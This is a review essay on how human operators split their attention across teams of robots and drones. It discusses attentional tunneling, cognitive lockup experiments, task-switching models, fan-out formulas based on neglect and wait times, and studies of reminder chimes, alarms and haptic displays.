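In *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams* (Wang, Kolling and colleagues, 2011), people used a team of 12 robots to search a large simulated office building for injured victims. The usual display showed live video from all 12, with a larger view of whichever robot the operator selected. The alternative replaced most of the live video with an "image queue", a filmstrip of still images that software picked from the robots' recorded video.

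The software favored images that showed a lot of floor the operator hadn't yet seen. If *a*(*I*) is the area visible in image *I*, and *S* is the total area in the images already viewed, then the priority of the image is

area of *a*(*I*) outside *S*.

An image that repeated an earlier view therefore dropped down the queue. In tests after 15 minutes of exploration, the ten best images covered 70% of the area that the robots had seen, and the first hundred covered 90%. The operator could go through the images at any speed while the robots kept exploring. Wang and colleagues found that people made fewer errors and had a lower workload with the queue than with live video.

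*Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams* reports a follow-up experiment with 30 people that supported only part of that result. Its software also gave priority to images likely to contain a victim. Each person controlled 12 robots for 15 minutes with each display. They found about the same number of victims either way, averaging 9.03 with live video and 8.73 with the queue. But with the queue they overlooked fewer victims who had appeared on camera, 7.17 compared with 8.67 with live video. Workload ratings did not differ overall.

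For half of the participants, the queue also drew boxes around possible victims. These participants marked about 53% more false locations than those who saw no boxes, and reported a higher workload. Some of the boxes were deliberate false alarms, and the queue sometimes showed a victim again after the operator had marked the location. It is evidently harder to help people interpret images than to help them look through them.

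The largest difference was in manual driving. People took direct control of a robot about 16 times per session with live video but less than once with the queue. According to Brooks and colleagues, operators using live video often drove a robot to work out where its camera was pointing, or stopped it to mark a victim's position. With the queue, a useful image stayed available after the robot moved on, so operators had less need to take over.

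This could reduce tunneling, because an operator driving one robot by hand has little attention left for the other eleven. But the results don't show how long people stayed with one robot or how long the others waited for help. The experiment therefore supports using the queue for search, but only indirectly supports using it to prevent neglect.

Earlier experiments with still images were less encouraging. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared live video with still panoramas for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. People found equal numbers of victims with each display but located them more accurately with live video. *Network centric control for multirobot teams in urban search and rescue* (Sycara, 2011) summarized this line of work and described a few well-chosen images as roughly comparable to continuous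 video.

A delay in viewing an image matters little when the victims can't move, but it matters much more for a delivery vehicle in traffic, where a picture from 30 seconds ago may show a hazard that has gone or omit one that has since appeared. A queue could suit routine fleet work, such as checking parcels or inspecting walls, but an operator steering a vehicle out of trouble would still need live video.

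### The picture and the difficulty of the task

Most of these experiments changed both what operators saw and what they had to do. In the drone experiments, pilots saw the magnified view only while they were also controlling the camera and answering a question about compass directions. Wickens and colleagues cited a study by Gugerty and Brooks in which drone pilots answered such questions correctly less than half the time for some camera angles, even with no other task.

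Several details of the 2002 experiment suggest that difficulty mattered more than the live picture. The camera view was on the screen throughout the flight, and pilots searched it for bunkers even in routine flight. The sound alarms still helped them then, and they were no slower to deal with a fault that began just after a bunker had come into view. The live picture alone therefore did not make them ignore the gauges, though a close-up may attract more attention than distant terrain.

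Operators' attention could also get stuck on a task with no picture. When a fault began just before a bunker came into view, pilots without support found only 17% of the bunkers, compared with about 50% otherwise. They were busy keying in the fault and typing coordinates, which isn't visually compelling. With sound alarms, they dealt with the fault 5 or 6 seconds sooner and most of the drop in detection disappeared. But the bunkers were hard to see and soon passed out of view, so even a brief and sensible look away could have caused a miss.

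Lewis similarly found that difficulty did more than compelling displays to produce tunneling. To test this directly in fleets, researchers could ask operators the same direction question about live video and about a frozen image while another vehicle had a fault. If faults went unattended equally long in both cases, removing the video wouldn't help much, and a north arrow on the camera picture might do more to help operators attend to other vehicles.

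## Are operators unable to switch, or do they choose to stay?

An operator may stay on a hard repair because it uses up the mental capacity needed to notice and handle other problems. Or the operator may be able to switch but choose not to, because returning to a half-finished repair takes effort. Training, rewards and clear priorities could reduce fixation if operators are choosing to stay, but they would do little for operators with no spare capacity.

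One explanation is that the mind has a single channel, meaning that some stage of thinking can serve only one task at a time and a second task has to wait. Schreuder and Mioch cite Pashler (1994), who used such a bottleneck to explain why people lose time when they switch tasks. In *The problem state bottleneck*, Borst (2012) modeled a narrower limit, in which people can hold the intermediate results of only one task at a time. An operator who looks away from vehicle 3 might then forget which ways round the van they have already tried.

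According to a resource explanation, tasks draw on a limited supply of mental effort, and a demanding repair leaves too little for anything else. If so, people could do two easy tasks at once, but lockup should get worse as the repair gets harder. Moray and Rotenberg's appeal to limited processing capacity could fit either this explanation or a single-channel explanation.

The third explanation is a decision bias, in which operators could deal with the other fault but put too much weight on finishing what they have started. If this is right, lockup should depend on how close they are to finishing, even when the work is no harder.

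A bottleneck alone does not easily explain long delays. According to *Executive Control*, switching between simple tasks can take several tenths of a second, whereas the operator in the invented fleet ignored the map for minutes. For a bottleneck to cause that delay, the repair would have to keep the channel busy almost continuously, but most repairs include moments with little to do, such as waiting for a vehicle to reverse. Some psychologists, including Meyer and Kieras, argue that even the short delays in laboratory tasks are partly strategic, because people can control when they start the second task.

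### Meij's tests of capacity and bias

In *Sticking to plans*, Meij (2004) tested these explanations with the fire-fighting task that Schreuder and Mioch later adopted. Two fires could burn at once, so participants had to decide which to fight. The first experiment showed that people locked up in this task, and later experiments varied the possible causes.

Meij tested capacity by making the priority and treatment of fires harder to diagnose. The second fire started either while participants were diagnosing the first or after they had finished. Mioch and colleagues report that the added complexity didn't change when people detected the second fire or how strongly they locked up. This is evidence against the resource explanation. If the harder diagnoses took longer, it is also evidence against the idea that a channel stays blocked until the diagnosis is complete.

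The result doesn't rule out a capacity limit, because even the harder diagnoses may have left participants with spare capacity. Mioch and her co-authors don't give the number of participants or the size of the effects in either of their two accounts, so it is hard to judge whether the experiment could have detected a modest difference. Lewis did find that difficulty increased tunneling, though in a different task.

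Meij also found that people locked up less when the benefits of switching obviously outweighed the drawbacks, which suggests that they had some control over lockup. But the drawbacks had to be disproportionately small before people would leave the current fire, and some lockup remained even then. Meij took this as evidence that their decisions were biased.

Another experiment varied how much participants had already invested in the first fire and how close they were to putting it out. Schreuder and Mioch report that large investments made lockup more likely when the fire was nearly out, but less likely when most of the work remained. The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue because of what one has already invested, can't by itself explain this pattern, because it predicts more persistence in both cases. Participants who had invested a lot and still had most of the work left may have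 reasonably concluded that the fire would take too long to put out.

Meij suggested that large investments made people feel short of time. Meij found no support for two other explanations: that participants had stopped monitoring the ship, and that they were too optimistic about how events would unfold.

### Being nearly finished

Schreuder and Mioch tested Meij's suggestion by varying time pressure. The urgent fire broke out after participants had asked either one or three questions about the ordinary fire, which needed three or four in all. To create time pressure, the experimenters allowed 20 or 25 seconds to put out the ordinary fire, instead of 55.

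Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 43% of the scenarios where they had asked three questions and 11% of those where they had asked one. Time pressure had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with closeness to completion. Singh writes in one passage of a review that time pressure increased lockup in this experiment, but a later passage and the original results contradict this.

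Preferring to finish a nearly completed task isn't necessarily a bias. The less work a repair still needs, the less time an immediate switch saves at the other fault, so an operator ten seconds from freeing vehicle 3 usually has good reason to finish. Stopping in the middle of a step can also make the repair harder to resume. *Executive Control* describes a study by Miller in which some people had to restart an interrupted task from the beginning.

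In the fire experiment, however, finishing the ordinary fire before switching to the urgent one was always a mistake. Participants gained one point for putting out an ordinary fire and three for an urgent one, and lost the same number if the fire burned down. The experimenters set the urgent fire's deadline so that anyone who put out the ordinary fire first would lose the urgent one and score −2. Without time pressure, participants who switched could return to the ordinary fire and score 4. With time pressure and only one question left, participants who switched lost the ordinary fire but still scored 2.

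Participants couldn't see the urgent fire's deadline, so those who stayed may have hoped to put out both fires. Staying made some sense under time pressure, when it was the only way to put out both, but there was little reason to stay with most of the 55 seconds left, because the ordinary fire could wait. People stayed about as often in both cases, which suggests they were following a habit of finishing more than weighing the payoffs.

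Each participant faced every test condition twice, and lockup fell from 34% of scenarios on the first attempt to 21% on the second. This drop suggests a habit, since a fixed limit on capacity would be unlikely to change so quickly, although practice may also have made the task less demanding. The closeness effect remained on the second attempt.

Singh suggests that the Zeigarnik effect, a tendency to remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, creates a tension that keeps people working. But a task is also unfinished after one question, so the effect doesn't explain why so many more people stayed after three.

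Professional pilots may be less influenced by how close a task is to completion. Iani and Wickens describe a study by Colvin (2000) in which pilots said they prioritized tasks by completeness, procedure and importance. In practice, importance strongly affected what they did, while completeness had only a limited effect. Training people to put importance first could explain the difference from the fire experiment, in which case experienced fleet operators might show less of this bias than that experiment's participants.

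### Time pressure and the number of tasks

Time pressure did appear to matter in the flight-simulator study, *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*. The fire experiment used fixed deadlines, and Schreuder and Mioch warned that changing deadlines might have a different effect. Another, simpler possibility is that a pilot with more to do starts a new task later without being fixated on anything.

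Mioch and colleagues had built both time pressure and the number of tasks into a model of a pilot. Each goal in the model has a priority, which rises while the goal waits. The modeled pilot switches only when another goal's priority exceeds that of the current goal by more than a switch cost:

switch cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active goals).

Time pressure is the time a task requires divided by the time available, and it has no effect in the model below 0.75. With two active goals and no time pressure, the switch cost is twice the starting cost. If the current task needs 88% of the time available, as in the fire experiment, the switch cost rises by 44%, to 2.88 times the starting cost. But Schreuder and Mioch found no sign that people became more reluctant to switch.

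With eight active goals, the switch cost is at least eight times the starting cost, so the model predicts that operators fixate more when more units need help. The researchers took most of the model's values from earlier literature and were still testing them. In a study of ship emergencies by Grootjen and colleagues, however, overloaded participants switched between tasks much more often than the optimal strategy required and showed no lockup. The formula is therefore a poor basis for predicting how operators would behave with eight units, let alone twenty.

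### Where people look and when they switch

An operator may also neglect a unit without deciding anything about it, by rarely looking at it. The SEEV model, described by Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) in *Discrete task switching in overload*, predicts where people look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly a part of the scene stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes there from where they are. Expectancy is the likelihood of finding something new there. Value is the importance of the task that the information serves, multiplied by the information's relevance to that task.

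The model recalculates these attractions about three times a second, and the eyes move or stay in proportion to them. Vehicle 3's video scores well on every factor because it is large and moving, the operator is already looking at it, it constantly supplies new information, and the repair depends on it. Vehicle 7's marker is small, and the operator may not expect it to change. Ideally, only expectancy and value would guide the eyes, and experts' scanning comes closer to this ideal than less skilled people's.

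Wickens and colleagues developed the Strategic Task Overload Management model, or STOM, to explain why someone who has seen a second fault leaves it waiting, which SEEV doesn't explain. STOM predicts whether an overloaded person will stay with the current task or switch, and to which alternative. An alternative is more attractive if it is easy, interesting or important, or if it has a salient reminder. People are also more likely to stay with their current task if it is interesting or important.

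The model also includes a general reluctance to switch. Wickens and colleagues combined 25 estimates from 15 studies and found that people stayed with the same task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 58% to 62%). Switching rates in individual experiments ranged from 28% to 48%. In many of these experiments, researchers told participants to do two tasks equally often and switch at random, which should have produced a switch about half the time.

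Most of the data concern choices made within about a second, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that operators tunnel 60% of the time. In the model, a new decision occurs roughly every 0.7 seconds. With a 60% chance of staying each time, the average stay would be less than two seconds, and fewer than 1% of stays would last beyond seven seconds. An average stay of six minutes would require about a 99.8% chance of staying at each decision. Most of a long fixation must therefore come from the particular task and situation rather than from a general reluctance to switch.

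Wickens and colleagues attributed the reluctance to switch partly to the mental effort involved. One of the studies they reviewed found that fluent bilinguals switched languages in 35% of cases, compared with 24% for people who were much stronger in English than in Spanish. Wickens and colleagues suggested that people under heavy load might switch so rarely that they tunnel. On this view, limited capacity causes tunneling by making switching a less attractive choice.

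Limited capacity may also make it harder to choose well. *Executive Control* describes an experiment in which Raby and Wickens had pilots fly approaches under increasing workload. The pilots generally dropped less important tasks first, but didn't reschedule the important ones optimally. Raby and Wickens concluded that scheduling uses mental resources that the tasks also need. An operator in the middle of a hard repair may be able to switch, but have too little capacity to judge whether switching is worthwhile.

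The evidence for several other influences in STOM is weaker. In 11 experiments, people chose the easier of two alternatives 63% of the time, but there was too little evidence to estimate how the difficulty of the current task affects whether people leave it. The model therefore gives current difficulty no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's results. It is also unclear whether people become more or less willing to leave a task as time passes, which seriously limits the model's ability to predict a six-minute fixation. Many of the experiments also didn't truly overload participants. Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017), in *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, reported growing support for the model's predictions but also new uncertainties.

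### Did prizes make pilots switch?

In the experiment that offered prizes, the Illinois drone pilots responded better to alarms during inspections. Wickens, Dixon and Chang took this as a sign that the earlier fixation had been partly a choice.

But the two experiments differed in more than the prizes. They used different pilots, and each pilot in the second flew with only one kind of support, whereas pilots in the first flew all three versions of the mission. Pilots who always had alarms may have learned to rely on them. The first experiment may also have failed to detect a real benefit from the alarms, in which case there was less fixation for the prizes to reduce.

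Pilots who were offered prizes but had no alarms still noticed faults much more slowly at some stages of flight than at others, so prizes were not enough to remove the delays. The prizes may have made pilots more willing to act on an alarm, but showing that would require comparing pilots with and without prizes.

Schreuder and Mioch's participants still fixated on one task even though the best scorer would win €20. With 46 people competing, the prize was worth an average of about €0.43 each, compared with $2.50 per pilot in the drone experiment, so it may have been too small to affect their behavior. The fire experiment had no unpaid group either.

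Even a randomized test of prizes could be hard to interpret, because people who try harder may also have more mental resources. A better test would randomly assign operators to bonuses of equal size, some mainly for the current repair and others mainly for the rest of the fleet. If the fleet bonus made operators check the other units more often and repair more slowly, they would evidently be choosing how to divide their attention. If they checked no more often, it would become more plausible that they cannot switch, though a strong habit could produce the same result.

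### When staying is sensible

To judge whether operators stay too long, a researcher also needs to know how long they should stay. Sheridan studied how often a supervisor should sample information in 1970, and the delivery-fleet calculation is a simple version of that problem. If a second of delay costs the same everywhere, each glance delays the repair by *g* seconds and new faults arrive elsewhere at a combined rate of *L* per second, the best interval between glances is

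*T* = √(2*g*/*L*).

For example, if each glance takes four seconds and a new fault occurs every 200 seconds on average, the best interval is 40 seconds. This assumes, as before, that there are no alarms and that fixes are instant. It also assumes that faults arrive at random at a steady rate, that a glance reveals every fault, and that harm builds up steadily.

Modest errors in timing do little harm. Glancing every 20 or 80 seconds causes only 25% more loss than glancing every 40 seconds, the best interval, but glancing every six minutes causes more than four and a half times as much. An experiment in which operators wait twice the best interval therefore shows a much less serious problem than one in which they wait nine times the best interval.

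The formula also shows why finishing first can make sense near the end of a repair. If the operator last looked *t* seconds ago and the repair needs *R* more seconds, about *Lt* faults are waiting on average, and looking now reveals them *R* seconds sooner. The glance is worthwhile only if *LtR* exceeds *g*. After 40 seconds without a look, the operator should glance up if more than 20 seconds of work remain, and otherwise finish first.

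In a fleet of eight, the assumed rate means that each of the other seven units fails about once every 23 minutes. If units in a fleet of twenty fail at the same rate and a glance still takes four seconds, the best interval between checks falls to about 24 seconds. If checking time grows in proportion to the number of units, the interval stays at 40 seconds, but each check takes about 11 seconds. These figures are only calculations, and the experiments on switching don't show how people would behave with twenty units.

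An operator can also stay on one unit too long because they misjudge the risk. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* presents a computational model of how people become more stable or more flexible as they adapt to the relative frequency of competing responses. If fleet operators do something similar, a long quiet period could teach them to look around less. In the example, an operator who thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are would glance around about every 126 seconds and incur 74% more loss than necessary. That operator needs better information about failure rates, which extra mental capacity or a prize would not provide.

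## What does an unwatched unit cost the fleet?

A unit that waits for help does less work, and one that waits too long may crash or be lost. Most attempts to measure these effects estimate how many units one operator can handle and how much waiting reduces that number. The calculation starts by assuming an operator who never keeps a unit waiting.

### From neglect time to fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich begin with a curve of a robot's effectiveness, which falls the longer its operator ignores it. The robot's neglect time is how long it can be ignored before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. In their example, a robot travels in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock, so its operator can leave it alone for longer where obstacles are sparse.

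Suppose that each unit has a neglect time (NT) of 180 seconds and an interaction time (IT) of 30 seconds. Each unit then goes through a 210-second cycle and occupies the operator for 30 seconds of it. In the other 180 seconds, the operator can help six more units, so fan-out (FO) is

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 180/30 + 1 = 7.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list this formula's assumptions: units request help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a unit needs attention, and the operator always attends to the right unit. The formula therefore assumes that attentional tunneling never happens.

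A high fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, and so raises fan-out, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the fleet grows and the operator has more to remember, so measurements from one robot may not apply to a fleet of ten.

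### Adding the time units spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to the formula. A unit may wait in a queue (WTQ) while the operator helps another, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness (WTSA) and doesn't realize that it needs help. Total wait time (WT) is the sum of all these waits:

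WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each unit in the example waits 30 seconds before every intervention, fan-out falls from seven to 180/(30 + 30) + 1 = 4. In this formula, a second of waiting reduces fan-out as much as a second of intervention.

That is reasonable when the operator sits idle without noticing the problem, because the operator's time is lost too. It is harder to justify when units queue, because the operator is busy helping another unit and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Tunneling can cause the same double counting. If an operator spends three minutes too long on vehicle 3 while vehicle 7 waits, those minutes add to both vehicle 3's interaction time and vehicle 7's wait time.

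The drop from seven to four therefore doesn't mean that three units stop working. If all the waiting is in queues, an operator with seven units is busy for 210 seconds of each 240-second cycle, or 87.5% of the time. Each unit works for 180 seconds of the cycle, so an average of 5.25 units are working at any moment, compared with six if no unit had to wait. However, Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance suffered significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator should have no more than five units.

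### Where the waiting came from

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defenses, in one half-hour session with seven events that required replanning and another with 13. The participants used one of four versions of the software:

- a table of the schedule;
- the same schedule as a graphical timeline;
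- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Total waiting includes the time a drone waited while the operator worked on its problem, which the formula counts as interaction time. Lost awareness caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 82 for interactions and 35 for queues. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target, which left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area.

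The shares did not differ significantly between the four versions of the software, but only three people used each one, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. In the harder session, adding the waits to the formula reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The reduction was 36% even with the software that armed and fired by itself.

These figures don't show how much of the waiting came from fixation. The experimenters counted lost-awareness time only when a drone needed help and the operator was not doing anything else. They counted queue time only when the operator finished with one drone and went straight to another that was waiting. If an operator fixated on one drone and then turned to the next, the delay would therefore count as queue time, as if it had been unavoidable. But the experimenters judged activity from mouse clicks and screen records, so someone staring at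 one drone's route without clicking could have looked idle. A long wait could also result from forgetting, boredom or a sensible decision to deal with something more urgent.

The clearest sign of fixation came from operators whose software suggested schedule changes. When they had nothing specific to do, they kept asking for later target times to smooth out busy periods the software predicted. Each suggestion dealt with only one conflict and could create another later in the schedule. A companion paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describes this as an inappropriate fixation on perfecting the whole schedule. In the harder session, these operators had significantly more lost-awareness waiting than those whose software armed and fired by itself. They were absorbed in a plan for all four drones, so operators can evidently neglect a fleet's immediate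 needs even while looking at a display of every unit.

### Testing the formulas with up to eight robots

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared both formulas with the performance of 12 people who controlled two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The operators had eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze, which then blew up and destroyed any robots still inside. To pick up each object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a robot's video.

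Teams of six and eight robots collected about three more objects than teams of two, but they lost significantly more robots than teams of two or four. When each object earned a point and each lost robot subtracted one, people scored best with four to six robots. Some people lost robots because they underestimated how long it would take to find a city, which resembles getting stuck on one unit's problem. Others misjudged the robots' speed or sent too many into the maze near the end.

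When the formula left out wait times, its estimate of fan-out rose almost in proportion to the number of robots in the team measured. People with only two robots often stepped in before a robot needed help, which shortened the measured neglect times. Neglect time therefore depended on the operator as well as the robot. Experiments on alarm queues also use "neglect time" to mean how long units were actually left alone, so their figures need adjusting before they are used in the fan-out formula.

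With wait times, the estimates were much more consistent but fell below the observed best of four to six, even though Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula as an upper limit. Double counting of queue time may be part of the reason. Olsen and Wood's measure in *Fan-out* instead uses the time a robot stays active. It was also inconsistent, and Crandall and Cummings note that the measure counts a robot as active even when it is doing nothing useful. Xu and colleagues still cited this version in 2026.

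Crandall and Cummings also used a simulation to estimate how often people attended to the robot that most needed them, and found that this happened less often as the team grew. But someone choosing at random would be right half the time with two robots and an eighth of the time with eight, so the decline doesn't by itself show that attention got worse.

### The long wait that an average hides

Suppose two operators each answer 20 calls for help, with an average wait of 30 seconds. Anna makes every unit wait 30 seconds, while Ben answers 19 calls immediately and leaves one unit waiting ten minutes. The formula gives both operators a fan-out of four. If a unit crashes after five minutes without help, Ben loses one and Anna loses none.

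Fan-out is also least sensitive to long waits, which matter most for safety. In the example, an average wait of ten seconds reduces it from 7 to 5.5, but lengthening the average wait from five minutes to ten reduces it only from about 1.5 to 1.3. Counting the waits that exceeded the time a unit could safely be left would be more useful for safety.

A low average workload doesn't prevent waiting either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be with ten robots learning manual tasks, using measurements from a single robot rather than a ten-robot test. For a test-tube task, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would keep the person busy about 31% of the time. The researchers caution that such averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long a robot might wait. If calls came at random, roughly a quarter would arrive while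 the person was helping another robot.

### Simulated rules for choosing the next vehicle

Nehme and Cummings used a computer model to test whether the order in which an operator helps vehicles affects performance. The simulated operator supervised three vehicles, including various mixtures of aircraft and boats. The vehicles could be left alone for 30, 60 or 120 seconds on average, and each interaction took about 10 seconds. Depending on the run, the operator helped either the vehicle that had been waiting longest or the waiting vehicle with the highest priority.

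Performance did not differ significantly between these rules at the study's strict threshold of 0.001 (*p* = 0.003). The priority rule increased the share of time the operator was busy by less than one percentage point. With three vehicles, the most important one would wait behind at most two others, so putting it first could save little time. The rule might matter more in a larger fleet, which these simulations did not include.

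The researchers also had the operator attend to vehicles early, after three-quarters or half of their neglect time. This usually reduced performance, because the extra interactions kept the operator busier and lengthened the queues. This suggests that unnecessary intervention can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that quick checks do, because each early visit was a full interaction of about 10 seconds.

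The model could hardly have shown the effects of tunneling. Under both rules, the operator always finished with one vehicle before turning to the next, so the simulations never tested whether breaking off would help. The model also assumed how workload affects awareness. If the operator is busy for a fraction *U* of the time, each vehicle's neglect time grows by a factor of

(*U* − 0.5)².

When busy 90% of the time, the simulated operator would be about 10 seconds late in deciding to help a vehicle with a 60-second neglect time. The delay cannot exceed a quarter of the neglect time, or 30 seconds for the vehicle that needs the least attention, so the simulated operator can't forget a vehicle for several minutes. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008) later compared a version of the model with experimental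 data, but the 2007 paper's comparison of rules involved no human operators.

### Finding one drone among seven

One effect of neglect is that the operator needs time to get back up to date, beginning with finding the right unit. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, measured this search time with five military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots gave tasks to a growing number of drones and were sometimes told to look at a particular one. An eye tracker recorded how long their gaze took to reach it on the map.

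| Drones | Responses | Median time to find the drone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Shillig and colleagues nevertheless concluded that awareness declined beyond two drones, and suggested that poor initial training had slowed some responses in the two-drone condition. But response times didn't rise steadily, and pilots were almost as fast with four drones as with two. The number of drones also grew during the session, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of a larger fleet.

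When pilots looked at the wrong drone first, it tended to be one they had handled recently. Their attention may linger on a drone after they finish with it, though Shillig and colleagues describe this only as an apparent tendency. The delays were short, with medians under a second. Pilots were also told when and where to look, so the experiment measured how well they remembered the drones' positions, not whether they would have checked a neglected drone unprompted.

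### The distracted operator who kept checking

An operator can neglect a fleet for much of a shift with little effect on performance if each period of inattention is short enough. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes a four-hour experiment that supports this. Each of the 30 people who provided usable data supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets. The software prompted them to review its plan only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat in groups of three and could talk, read, eat or use the internet.

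The best performer concentrated on the task 75% of the time. Hart reports that the runner-up was distracted 37% of the time, while *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) gives the figure as "almost one third". The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate but checked his vehicles 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds. The woman he debated rarely checked hers and was not among the top eight.

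Cummings and colleagues report that the runner-up did only 1% worse than the winner. That figure is the gap between their scores as a share of the whole scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 8. The winner scored 0.23 and the runner-up 0.28, which is about 22% higher, but both scores were close to perfect.

His success fits the earlier calculation that occasional checks can prevent most of the harm from neglect. But Hart picked him out after seeing the results, so his case can't prove that frequent checking caused his high score. Two others in the top eight were distracted about 70% of the time, although more focused attention predicted better performance across all participants.

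Looking away from the simulated vehicles also carried little risk, because they took almost an hour to cross the map and moved only about 2% of the way during an 86-second absence. A delivery vehicle traveling at 15 kilometers an hour would cover about 360 meters in that time. It is also easier to look away from a debate than from a half-finished repair.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage the runner-up's habit with chimes that reminded people to check. Nine people each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without, and the chimes made no significant difference to their scores. The participants were distracted only 12% of the time, so they had little need for reminders, and some found the chimes confusing when they were already working. The most distracted participant scored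 above the group average with chimes and below it without them. His own score was lower with chimes, but that was his first session, so he may have improved with practice.

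## Do alarms pull operators off the troubled unit?

The reminder chimes in the boredom experiment sounded whether or not anything was wrong. An alarm should be more useful, because it sounds only when software detects a fault. But several steps must succeed before an operator absorbed in another unit responds usefully.

Suppose an alarm sounds when vehicle 7 stops across the driveway while the operator is backing vehicle 3 away from the van. The operator has to hear the alarm and understand that it means a blocked driveway and not, say, a low battery. The blockage has to seem more urgent than moving vehicle 3. The operator then has to find vehicle 7 and do something useful.

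People can fail at any of these steps. The Flight 401 crew apparently never heard their chime, whereas many of Schreuder and Mioch's participants finished dealing with an ordinary fire despite a more urgent one. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, an alarm produces the right response only 66% of the time. Making the alarm impossible to miss would raise that to just 73%.

### Getting the operator's attention

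A sound has an advantage over a colored marker because the operator doesn't have to be looking at it. *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues, 2011) presents a model that scores how much two tasks conflict, from 0 to 1. Two visual tasks on separate displays score 1.0, while watching and listening score 0.7. Two listening tasks score 0.9, so an alarm should work less well when the operator is also listening to a busy radio. These rough values come from theory, and the researchers had not yet checked the model against the performance of drone pilots.

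A visual alert for one vehicle can also make an operator miss a change elsewhere. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people watched video from an aircraft and a ground vehicle. They often failed to notice that a target's icon had moved on the map, especially when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing.

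In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Donmez, Cummings and Graham (2009) tested sound signals with people supervising up to four simulated drones. The drones could drift off course or fall behind schedule. For each problem, operators heard either a continuous sound that tracked the drone's state or a separate alert when the drone crossed a limit. They responded better to course deviations with the continuous sound. But the continuous course signal made the alerts for late drones less effective and interfered with responses to late drones when people supervised several at once.

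The continuous sound may have drowned out the beeps, or following it may have used up the operators' attention. Changing the pitch could solve the first problem but not the second. A 2007 report by Graham and Cummings apparently describes the same experiment, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Signals on the skin

To avoid this interference, the group tested displays that signal through touch. In *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008), 13 people, most of them from the researchers' own laboratory, supervised four simulated drones while listening to radio chatter and clicking a button whenever they heard the word "push". The researchers analyzed data from 12 of them.

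A wristband signaled course deviations, and an inflatable vest signaled late arrivals. In the continuous version, the wristband buzzed throughout the session, more strongly and more often as a drone drifted, and the vest stayed inflated until the operator dealt with the delay. In the threshold version, the wristband buzzed for 0.6 seconds when a drone was 10 degrees off course, and the vest inflated for two seconds.

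Participants missed one of 92 course deviations and none of the late arrivals. They took less than 13 seconds on average to respond to a deviation and less than 8 seconds for a late arrival. They corrected deviations about 2.5 seconds sooner with continuous buzzing (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7), but dealt with late arrivals about 1.7 seconds sooner with the two-second squeeze (0.3 to 3.2).

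The continuous wristband also gave earlier warning, since it was already buzzing before a drone reached 10 degrees, which could explain its advantage. In the vest comparison, the experimenters excluded five unusually slow responses of 34 to 42 seconds, four of them from the threshold version. Including them would add about three seconds to that version's average and less than one to the other's, which would probably eliminate the threshold version's advantage.

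In most of the excluded cases, the vest had apparently malfunctioned or the wearer could barely feel it. Leaving these cases out makes sense when comparing two inflation patterns, but they are some of the most important results for a fleet manager deciding whether to rely on a vest, because they show how slowly people respond when the signal doesn't reach them.

The signals also caused problems at later steps. The continuous vest inflated more bladders for higher-priority targets, but most wearers couldn't tell the levels apart. The wristband conveyed how far off course a drone was but didn't identify the drone, so participants had to find it on the map. One participant worried about putting off dealing with a late drone and then forgetting it, and suggested adding pulses to the inflated vest as a reminder.

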